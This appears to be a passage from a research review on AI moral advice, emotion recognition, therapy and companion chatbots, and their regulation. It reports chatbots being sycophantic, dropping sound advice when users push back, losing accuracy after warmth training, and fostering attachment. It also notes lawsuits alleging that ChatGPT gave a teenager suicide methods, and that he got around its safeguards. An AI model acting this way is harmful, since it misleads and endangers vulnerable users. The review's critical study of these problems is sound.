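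Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. They had 900 people rate both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters considered GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

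These experiments show that people like the advice, which is weak evidence that it is good. In the medical experiments, physicians could show when laypeople's trust was misplaced, but nobody can check moral advice this way. People's preferences also depend on what they know about the source. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a 2026 study, people preferred GPT-4's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first, in 47% once they could see its quality, and in 53.7% when they did not know its source.

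### Whether the advice changes minds

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording. Some replies argued for the sacrifice and others against it.

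In an online experiment, Krügel and colleagues then showed each participant one of these replies, followed by one of two dilemmas. In the first, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the second, pushing a large stranger off a bridge stops the trolley before it reaches the five. Participants leaned towards the advice, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human adviser, and in the bridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority view. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the advice and its source, so the results may not apply to less attentive readers.

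Later studies found that AI advice had a similar influence. Ikeda (2024) reports in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, although some decisions did not change. In a dissertation, Wolff found AI advice as persuasive as human advice across twenty everyday dilemmas.

Judgements about imaginary trolleys have no real consequences, but in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They considered the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell them what they wanted to hear. Donations did not differ between the groups. This is some reason to doubt that chatbots easily change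 what people do. Most people have donated before, though, and the result may not hold for less familiar decisions, such as one about a relative's ventilator.

### A bias towards doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for patterns in models' inconsistent moral advice. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four experiments. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did (omission bias). They also tended to answer "no" however the question was framed, which the people did not. Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday problems from Reddit.

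In the last experiment, the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot had strong biases, while the version without that training did not. Training the model to give replies that people like may therefore have introduced the biases, which is another reason not to use people's ratings as the test.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) extended this work to 218 dilemmas and 13 models. Each dilemma has two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for the driver's word to put the deer out of its misery. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver stops him. A model that answers "no" both to giving the word and to stopping the friend leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

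Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in 17.9% of the dilemmas, Grok 4.3 in 11.9% and GLM-4.6 in 25.2%. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, did so in 55.0%. The dilemmas were harder than average, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a model playing different moral philosophers gave conflicting answers. Five of the models averaged 7.5% on a random sample of dilemmas, compared with 16.6% on the harder ones. The test did not include the newest leading models, whose rates may be lower.

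A model that rarely answers "no" to both versions of a dilemma can still give inconsistent advice. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6.3% of dilemmas, but it answered "yes" to both in 22.7%, which is equally inconsistent. The test also cannot separate omission bias from a habit of saying "no", because "no" always means doing nothing. Researchers could separate the two by asking, in a third version, whether the driver should leave things as they are.

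Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on eight of the models. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average share of double "no" answers fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, though double "yes" answers rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking for a tentative answer, then the best argument against it, then a final answer, as a careful user might, raised the share of double "no" answers to 40.4%, perhaps because the models defended their first answer.

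### One decision in two wordings

The daughter's question can be put in the same two ways. Suppose that her father has been unconscious for weeks after a stroke and his doctors do not expect him to wake. Years ago he remarked that he would not want to live on a machine. The doctors have told her that they would consider either decision acceptable. She could describe her choice to a chatbot in either of these wordings:

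- The ventilator will keep running unless I agree to stop it. Should I agree?
- The doctors will stop the ventilator tomorrow unless I ask them to continue. Should I ask?

| Answer to the first wording | Answer to the second wording | What happens to her father |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The doctors stop the ventilator in both cases |
| No | Yes | The ventilator keeps running in both cases |
| No | No | It keeps running in the first case, and the doctors stop it in the second |
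| Yes | Yes | The doctors stop it in the first case, and it keeps running in the second |

Even without knowing whether stopping or continuing is right, a reader can tell that one of the answers in the last two rows is wrong, because they lead to different outcomes. If a share q of pairs lead to different outcomes, at least q/2 of all answers are wrong, since each of those pairs contains one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was inconsistent in about 18% of Lee and colleagues' pairs, so at least about 9% of its answers to those dilemmas were wrong. The inconsistency rate sets no upper limit on wrong answers, because an adviser that always recommended continuing ventilation would be consistent even where stopping was right.

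This calculation assumes that each dilemma has a right answer. If both outcomes are acceptable, neither answer is wrong, but whether the father lives then depends on how the hospital worded a form.

It also assumes that the two wordings are morally equivalent. Some people would deny this because they think it is worse to bring about a death than to let one happen, so they could answer "no" to both on principle. An adviser that holds this view should explain it in both replies, so that the daughter can decide whether she shares it. Lee and colleagues' main test allowed only a one-word answer, so a principled "no" looked the same as a biased one. The second wording could also suggest that the doctors favour stopping, which would be a good reason to answer differently, so both versions need to include the doctors' statement that either decision is acceptable.

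Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", even though the labels have no moral relevance.

### Moral competence and moral performance

An adviser might tell the daughter to follow her father's wishes merely because texts about ventilators usually recommend it. The advice would be sensible here, but it might stay the same even if the father had changed his mind last month. In a 2026 Nature paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities address this problem by distinguishing moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally.

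A paper co-authored by the philosopher Joshua May describes three obstacles to testing AI models for moral competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning that it encountered in training, moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and people in different cultures weigh those considerations differently. The UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, explains the paper's proposed tests with May's help.

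Testers would detect imitation by writing unfamiliar cases, including one about artificial insemination with a very tangled family relationship. They would also put each case in several wordings and formats, then change one detail at a time. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account. Changing the day of the week should not affect its answer. Cultural disagreement is harder to deal with, and Haas and colleagues suggest that writing tests for different cultures may take an international effort.

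May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that some studies have understated what models can do. When leading models listed the considerations an analysis of a case should cover, they included 83–89% of those human experts had listed. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters, but listing considerations is easier than weighing them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests these skills separately, along with the ability to notice missing information. For example, a good adviser would ask whether the father had ever put his wishes in writing.

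Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across a huge number of cases. This is their reply to an objection a hospital might raise, that it needs good advice, whatever produces it, and that testers see only the answers anyway. In practice, they are asking for a wider range of tests, which would be useful even to someone who thinks that no machine can understand morality or deserve trust.

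### Support for hospital ethics consultation

Committees usually receive the cases on which reasonable people disagree, so an adviser needs to recognise when a decision is close. A Penn State study of kidney allocation suggests that models do this badly. Researchers asked leading models which of several patients should get the only available kidney, and compared their answers with those people had given in earlier studies. Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?* that the models prioritised different attributes from people and showed little of the indecision that people express. Differing from the public is not necessarily a mistake, but a committee that receives a confident answer may not realise that the case needs discussion.

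A hospital can test which values a model tends to favor. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put 50 clinical cases to 12 models, ten times each, to infer their values from their decisions. In one case, parents ask the doctors to continue all life-sustaining treatment. An update can change which values a model favors. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice became more utilitarian from one version to another, giving more weight to the total good and harm done. None of these studies tested a model in a working ethics service, so they do not show whether a model would improve a committee's decisions.

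### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

In many countries, a daughter making medical decisions for her father is supposed to decide as he would have done, not according to what she prefers or thinks best for him. This standard is called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision is the right one to follow.

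Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. Researchers can test them by asking patients about imaginary situations and having relatives predict the answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, predicting refusal every time would be more accurate than most relatives. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives may also suffer great stress from feeling solely responsible for the decision.

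In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how a model would use large surveys of people's age, religion, education, attitudes and treatment preferences to estimate what a similar patient would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version for individuals, known as P4. Developers would further train a language model on material from one person's life, such as social media posts, emails or earlier treatment choices. The daughter could then ask it whether her father would have accepted the ventilator.

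Developers could test such a predictor the same way relatives are tested. They would need about 650 patients for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 68% to 75%, if each method were tested on different patients. The test would still measure accuracy against what people expect to want, and some people change their minds when they become ill.

Critics of the original predictor argue that it threatens autonomy, because a decision about the father should reflect his own values and not those of other men of his age and religion. P4 is partly a response to this, since it uses his own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised version too. One possible reason is that if his emails plainly state that he would refuse a ventilator, his daughter can read them herself, and if they are all about football, a model has little evidence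 of his wishes. Thousands of messages may contain a pattern that no reader would notice, but developers would have to demonstrate this by showing that P4 predicts patients' wishes more accurately than both relatives and the simpler predictor.

Personal data may also reduce unfairness without removing it. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes this partly to historical mistrust. A model trained on such records could misclassify distrust of doctors as a wish for every treatment. A model of one patient should make this error less often, unless that patient left few records.

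Even perfect predictions would face another objection. People's choices deserve respect partly because they made them, and a prediction is not a choice. A husband who correctly predicts how his wife will vote still may not cast her vote. Defenders can reply that the father can no longer choose, so the alternative is someone else's guess, and a more accurate guess shows more respect for the life he wanted. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts substituted judgement, but the father may have cared more about who decided than about what they decided, and may have wanted his daughter to make the decision even if she got it wrong.

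The best approach is to ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, what data it may use and how much weight it should have. Using it would then follow their own choice. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write down their treatment wishes, and many would probably not record this choice either. Software that helps people discuss and record their wishes while they can may therefore be more useful than software that guesses them later.

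### What could be assured

No assessor can certify that an adviser will give the daughter the right answer, but evidence could support narrower claims, such as that the advice stays the same when irrelevant details change. Testers can count reversals in pairs like the ventilator wordings, and should also repeat each wording to see how often the answer changes by chance. When Lee and colleagues asked models for a direct answer, even the most consistent one, GPT-4o, gave contradictory answers in about 15% of pairs.

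Stability has no value if an adviser tells everyone the same thing, so the advice also has to respond to relevant changes. If the father had refused ventilation in writing last month, people who disagree about the original case could still agree that this is a reason to stop. Testers can therefore check whether the advice shifts toward stopping without agreeing on the final answer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) applies this idea to treatment recommendations. It adds a patient's statement to a case, for instance that quality of life matters more than length of life, and compares how aggressive the recommended treatment is with and without the statement.

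The adviser should also give its reasons, so that the daughter can see where she disagrees. But a reason that sounds principled may have had little effect on the answer. When Lee and colleagues had models reason step by step, the models used the language of moral principles in 45% of the cases where they still answered "no" to both versions. Testers can check a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the chatbot recommends stopping because of the father's old remark, the recommendation should weaken when testers remove the remark.

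People affected by the advice need a way to contest it. New facts and good arguments should be able to change it, but insistence alone should not. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how models respond when a patient or caregiver favours an inferior option. By the fifth turn of the conversation, models had switched their advice in about 45% of cases, compared with about 15% when the speaker was neutral. A chatbot that changes its advice this easily does not offer a real way to contest it, so hospitals should let families take disagreements to people who can review the case.

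Finally, a named person should make the decision and be ready to explain it. None of the tests can show that a particular answer is right, and that person can find out things that nobody typed into the chatbot, such as whether the father's remark was a joke. As with physicians' plans, writing down a provisional view before reading the advice may help guard against automation bias. A hospital can arrange this for its ethics service. The maker of a general chatbot can test for stability and sensitivity but cannot appoint someone to decide, so the daughter who asks it at home has to judge the advice herself.

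## AI that reads emotions or offers emotional support

One kind of affective AI deals with human emotion and has two functions that need different evidence: inferring what a person feels from their face, voice or writing, and responding in a way meant to comfort or treat them. A system can do either without the other. A camera system in a lorry may classify the driver as angry without ever speaking to him, while a chatbot can send a kind reply to anyone who mentions a death without inferring what that person feels.

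### Whether a face shows what a person feels

Companies that sell emotion recognition have usually assumed that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, and therefore that software that detects a scowl has detected anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption against four criteria. People must make the expression often when they feel the emotion (reliability) and rarely when they don't (specificity). Both patterns must hold across cultures and situations (generalisability), and there must be independent evidence that people felt the emotion (validity).

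An analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people made the expected facial expression in only about 22% of emotional episodes, with averages from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In one study, only 25 of 119 judo fighters smiled after winning in the way that is supposed to show genuine happiness, with wrinkles at the corners of the eyes. In another, all eight winners who smiled this way were interacting with someone at the time. Most studies did not report how often people made the expected expression without feeling the emotion, but people scowl when they are confused or concentrating as well as when they are angry.

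Software has to reason backwards, from the face to the emotion. Suppose that a driver is angry 5% of the time, scowls 22% of the time when angry, and scowls 5% of the time otherwise, perhaps because the sun is low. (Apart from the 22%, these figures are invented.) Then

P(angry | scowl) = (0.05 × 0.22) / (0.05 × 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.19

Software that detected scowls perfectly would still be wrong about anger four times out of five, because scowling is only weakly linked to anger.

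Detecting facial movements is also harder outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues report that automated systems matched trained human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%. Newer software is probably better, but both figures measure agreement about muscle movements, not emotions.

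Research across cultures gives a more favourable picture, at least for averages. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* studied how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos. Viewers' average expressions predicted the average feeling a video produced. Facial movements had largely the same meaning in each culture, although many expressions in Japan were subtler. Individuals varied a great deal, however. The study is therefore good evidence that a film studio could use viewers' faces to learn how an audience responds to a scene, but much weaker evidence that a manager could use software to learn how one employee feels.

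Test material can make emotion-reading software look better than it is. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, criticise the field for relying on posed faces and for confusing what a person feels with what observers read into the person's face. Software that scores well on photographs labelled by observers has learned to predict observers' opinions. Even posed expressions of the same emotion vary. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had expressions that were at least moderately reliable and specific.

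### Finding something to measure against

A test of emotion recognition needs a reference standard, an independent measure of what was true in each case. A blood test can serve as one for the man with chest pain, but emotions have no equivalent. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measurement that reliably separates one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. The best available standard is usually the person's own report at the time, although people sometimes misjudge or hide their feelings. Developers should collect these reports during real events, from the kinds of people who will use the product, and publish the error rate for each group.

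The maker of a driver-monitoring system can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what it claims. If the camera only warns of drowsiness, the maker can check the warnings against slow reactions or drifting out of lane in a simulator, without knowing what the driver feels. If the maker also claims that the camera detects anger, it needs separate evidence, which the driving data will not provide.

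Pain assessment is harder, especially when patients cannot rate their own pain. Developers can test software against the ratings of patients who can speak, but accuracy in this group does not establish accuracy in patients who cannot give a rating, such as some care-home residents with advanced dementia. For these patients, developers have to rely on nurses' observations, and software trained on these may reproduce the nurses' mistakes, such as missing pain in someone whose face barely moves because of Parkinson's disease. Developers can partly check the software by testing whether its score rises during a procedure known to hurt and falls after an effective painkiller.

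### Trials of therapy chatbots

A chatbot may help people without inferring their emotions accurately, so researchers can test emotional support by whether people get better. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau studied 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

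Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among depressed participants who used Therabot. Their scores dropped by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale over eight weeks, but scores in the waiting-list group, which did not use the chatbot, dropped by 4.2 points, more than half as much. The difference is still substantial, and the trial also found benefits for anxiety and eating disorders. But people on a waiting list know that they are getting no treatment, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from Therabot's therapy and how much from attention and hope. It also did not compare Therabot with human therapists.

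Staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them and intervened 28 times for 106 users, 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions. The trial did not test what a company would be offering if it released the same software without the staff.

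The result is even weaker evidence about a general chatbot, which has different training and usually no clinician monitoring the conversation. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes a warning from Heinz and colleagues that developers of companion chatbots neither train nor evaluate them for treating clinical-level symptoms.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment in a small three-week trial of 147 adults. The app and ChatGPT each lowered scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation relative to no treatment. Neither significantly affected scores on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

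This is some evidence that talking to ChatGPT can help people with mild symptoms. The trial was too small to show that specialised design is pointless, since it could easily have missed a real difference. Kuta also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the results are a poor guide to how either product performs with the people at greatest risk. No safety incidents were reported among the 104 people assigned to a chatbot, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be almost 3%.

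According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), university students who used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks had less anxiety at the end than students in face-to-face group therapy. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which may describe the same trial, reports that 56.5% of participants in the AI group who began with clinical levels of anxiety no longer had them afterwards, compared with 10.4% in group therapy. However, the group therapy did not significantly reduce anxiety compared with the waiting list, which makes it a weak comparison for the AI on this measure.

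*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found that these chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies but had almost no effect on anxiety across eight. The depression results varied widely between studies, so a buyer should look for a trial of the particular product rather than rely on the average.

### What warmth does to accuracy

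Emotional-support products are usually designed to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this warmth makes models less reliable. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the results. They gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine.

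The warm versions made more mistakes in all four areas:

| Type of question | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical examination questions | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common myths | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the typical effect on plain questions.

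Suppose the daughter tells a chatbot that she is heartbroken, and that patients like her father usually wake if their families wait long enough. His doctors have told her otherwise. The chatbot could comfort her by agreeing, but she might then base the decision on a false belief. A good reply would be kind about her grief and still correct her about his chances.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct replies and found no similar decline, so retraining itself was not the cause. The warm models' shorter replies explained little of the gap. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

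The models date from 2024. A developer who trains for warmth and accuracy together may be able to avoid the trade-off, and telling models to be warm, without retraining them, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The study therefore does not prove that every warm chatbot is less truthful, but a developer who changes a product's tone has to test its accuracy again.

### Emotional reliance

Support can also do harm if people come to depend on it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

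People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study had no comparison with people who didn't use a chatbot. Most participants were far from dependent, with an average dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

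With usage time held constant, people assigned to have personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot. A company therefore cannot assume that steering users away from personal subjects will prevent dependence.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. On average, chatting with Replika did not significantly change users' social health.

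*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides the best evidence that design affects attachment. It reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal numbers while it ran to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. There was no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. Because people were assigned to versions at random, prior loneliness is unlikely to explain the difference.

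Attachment is not in itself harmful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on companions as mixed, with some studies finding less loneliness and others more. But it is a warning sign if attachment grows and the benefit does not, and a company that measured only how often people return would count this as success. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment, so a rule that banned only the most extreme designs would miss them.

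Interviews and chat records give an idea of what dependence is like. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote of feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". Others had grown used to an AI companion's affection and were upset when its behaviour changed. An update that makes a chatbot safer on average may still distress such users.

### The lawsuits over suicides

The most serious claims about AI emotional support are in lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, it said that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using ChatGPT, that he violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards,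 and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In an earlier suit, a Florida mother alleged that a companion chatbot on Character.AI had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Character.AI pointed to the safety features it had added and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. Google, also a defendant, said it had not designed or managed the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims did not go to trial.

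Many more cases have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's allegation that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases. Google faces a new suit, described in Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026).

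Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that October over various alleged violations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations.

A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, and complaints, like other reports of harm, do not show how often harm occurs. If a court sees the full conversations, they can establish what a chatbot wrote. It is much harder to establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, since people who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in one.

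If OpenAI's count in the Raine case is right, it also shows a weakness in the safeguard, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times without anyone else learning that the user is in danger.

### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work and in education. Its preamble cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified.

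The ban has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but the exception is narrow under the European Commission's guidelines, and an employer cannot use it to justify monitoring staff for burnout. Under the Act, pain and fatigue also count as physical states rather than emotions. A haulage company may therefore use a camera that detects drowsiness, but not one that rates its drivers' moods. Neither provision is evidence that a product works. Software that assesses pain in people with dementia, for example, may be legal but lack a good reference standard to test it against.

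In the United States, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not yet authorised any. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, then versions sold without a prescription or intended for younger people. Each change removes a safeguard or adds a more vulnerable group, so evidence for the first version would not be enough for the others. The committee only advises the FDA and did not approve any product.

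Several states have passed their own laws. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing mental health care. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

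The first two laws depend heavily on what a company offers or advertises. Someone in Chicago can still talk to a general chatbot about depression every night, and its maker can say it never offered therapy. The companion laws come closer to regulating the conversation itself, but a company's procedure may still not work.

### The evidence such systems need

A developer of a support chatbot should first state whether it is meant to treat an illness or only to keep people company. A chatbot meant for treatment should be judged by changes in users' symptoms, preferably assessed by clinicians who do not know which treatment each person received. Studies should compare it with another form of support as well as a waiting list, and should follow participants for more than eight weeks.

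Crisis detection needs its own test, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it screens hundreds of millions of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 99% of them would miss 12,000 a week. If it also raised a false alarm for 1% of everyone else, it would flag another 8 million people, and about seven in eight alarms would be false. The psychiatric triage test described earlier suggests that models also underrate emergencies in which nobody mentions suicide.

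Detecting that a user is in danger only helps if the user then gets useful support. A company should measure how many people in danger reach a human being and how long it takes, rather than how often the chatbot displays a telephone number. It also has to plan for false alarms, since sending the police to someone who was joking or writing a novel can do harm. The company could first offer an immediate conversation with a trained counsellor, which would require having counsellors available at all hours.

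The tests have to cover long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. A test that opens with an explicit statement of suicidal intent would miss this problem, and would also miss a risk that builds up over weeks of ordinary talk. Simulated users make long tests practical. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations to assess a mental health chatbot, and *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) combined artificial users with clinical experts. But simulated patients were easier to help than real ones in the Oxford trial, so developers should also study real conversations, with users'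 consent, before they rely on results from simulations.

Every trial of a support chatbot should measure dependence before use, during use and after access ends. The questions should cover distress when the chatbot is unavailable and time spent with other people. Companies can randomly assign features such as expressions of affection or reminders to return to users, as the steering study did with relationship-seeking. If a feature increases attachment without helping people get better, the company should remove it.

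Developers can test truthfulness under emotional pressure by asking the same factual question in a neutral message, in one that expresses sadness, and in one that adds a false belief. They should set the largest acceptable difference in error rates beforehand and repeat the test after every change of model or tone. Some questions should have unwelcome answers, such as whether the daughter's father is likely to wake. Raters can judge kindness separately, so that an accurate but cruel model does not pass.

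## Proposals to give AI emotion-like caution

The other kind of affective AI has internal states that work somewhat like emotions. A doctor who is afraid of missing a heart attack asks one more question before diagnosing a strained muscle and sending the patient home. A language model produces that question only if its training has made those words likely, and omitting it has no consequences for the model. Some researchers conclude that a machine would be safer if something like fear or concern influenced its decisions.

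The idea has some support from psychology. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, cites a meta-analysis in which fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and fewer risky decisions. But cautious decisions are not always correct. The proposals also differ in what the machine is meant to fear: harm to a patient, an event its designers have labelled a catastrophe, or damage to itself.

### A fear module for medical AI

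*Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (2025), an article in the journal AI, proposes a "fear module" that would monitor a medical system's decisions. Fear is a metaphor here, and the article does not claim that the module would feel anything. Its main example is software that considers whether to recommend surgery on an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery of the brain:

1. The module estimates the probability of serious harm from scans and test results. In this case it finds a 7% risk of catastrophic bleeding.
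2. It estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The patient's anatomy is unusual, so the uncertainty is high.
3. It takes past errors and near misses into account, because its training penalised actions that had led to harm.
4. It combines risk, benefit and uncertainty into one score. If the score falls below a limit, the software refers the case to a neurosurgeon instead of recommending the operation.

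The score is

U = w₁R − w₂B − w₃UQ

where R is the risk, B the expected benefit, UQ the uncertainty, and the w's are adjustable weights. As printed, the formula treats risk the wrong way round. Suppose that all the weights are 1, the benefit is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.3. An operation with a 7% risk scores −0.73, and one with a 50% risk scores −0.30. With a limit of −0.5, the software would refer the safer operation to a surgeon and recommend the more dangerous one. Swapping the signs of R and B corrects this. Elsewhere the article suggests intervening when risk is above one limit and confidence is below another, which would let through an operation that the software was sure was dangerous.

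These are probably slips, but testing the formula on a few cases would have revealed them. The article acknowledges that the module is untested, with no direct evidence that it would outperform a system without one. It also acknowledges that penalising risky actions is not new, and that calling the mechanism fear mainly adds emphasis and transparency. In practice, the module is a risk threshold with a handover to a person, much like other fail-safe designs.

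### Intrinsic fear

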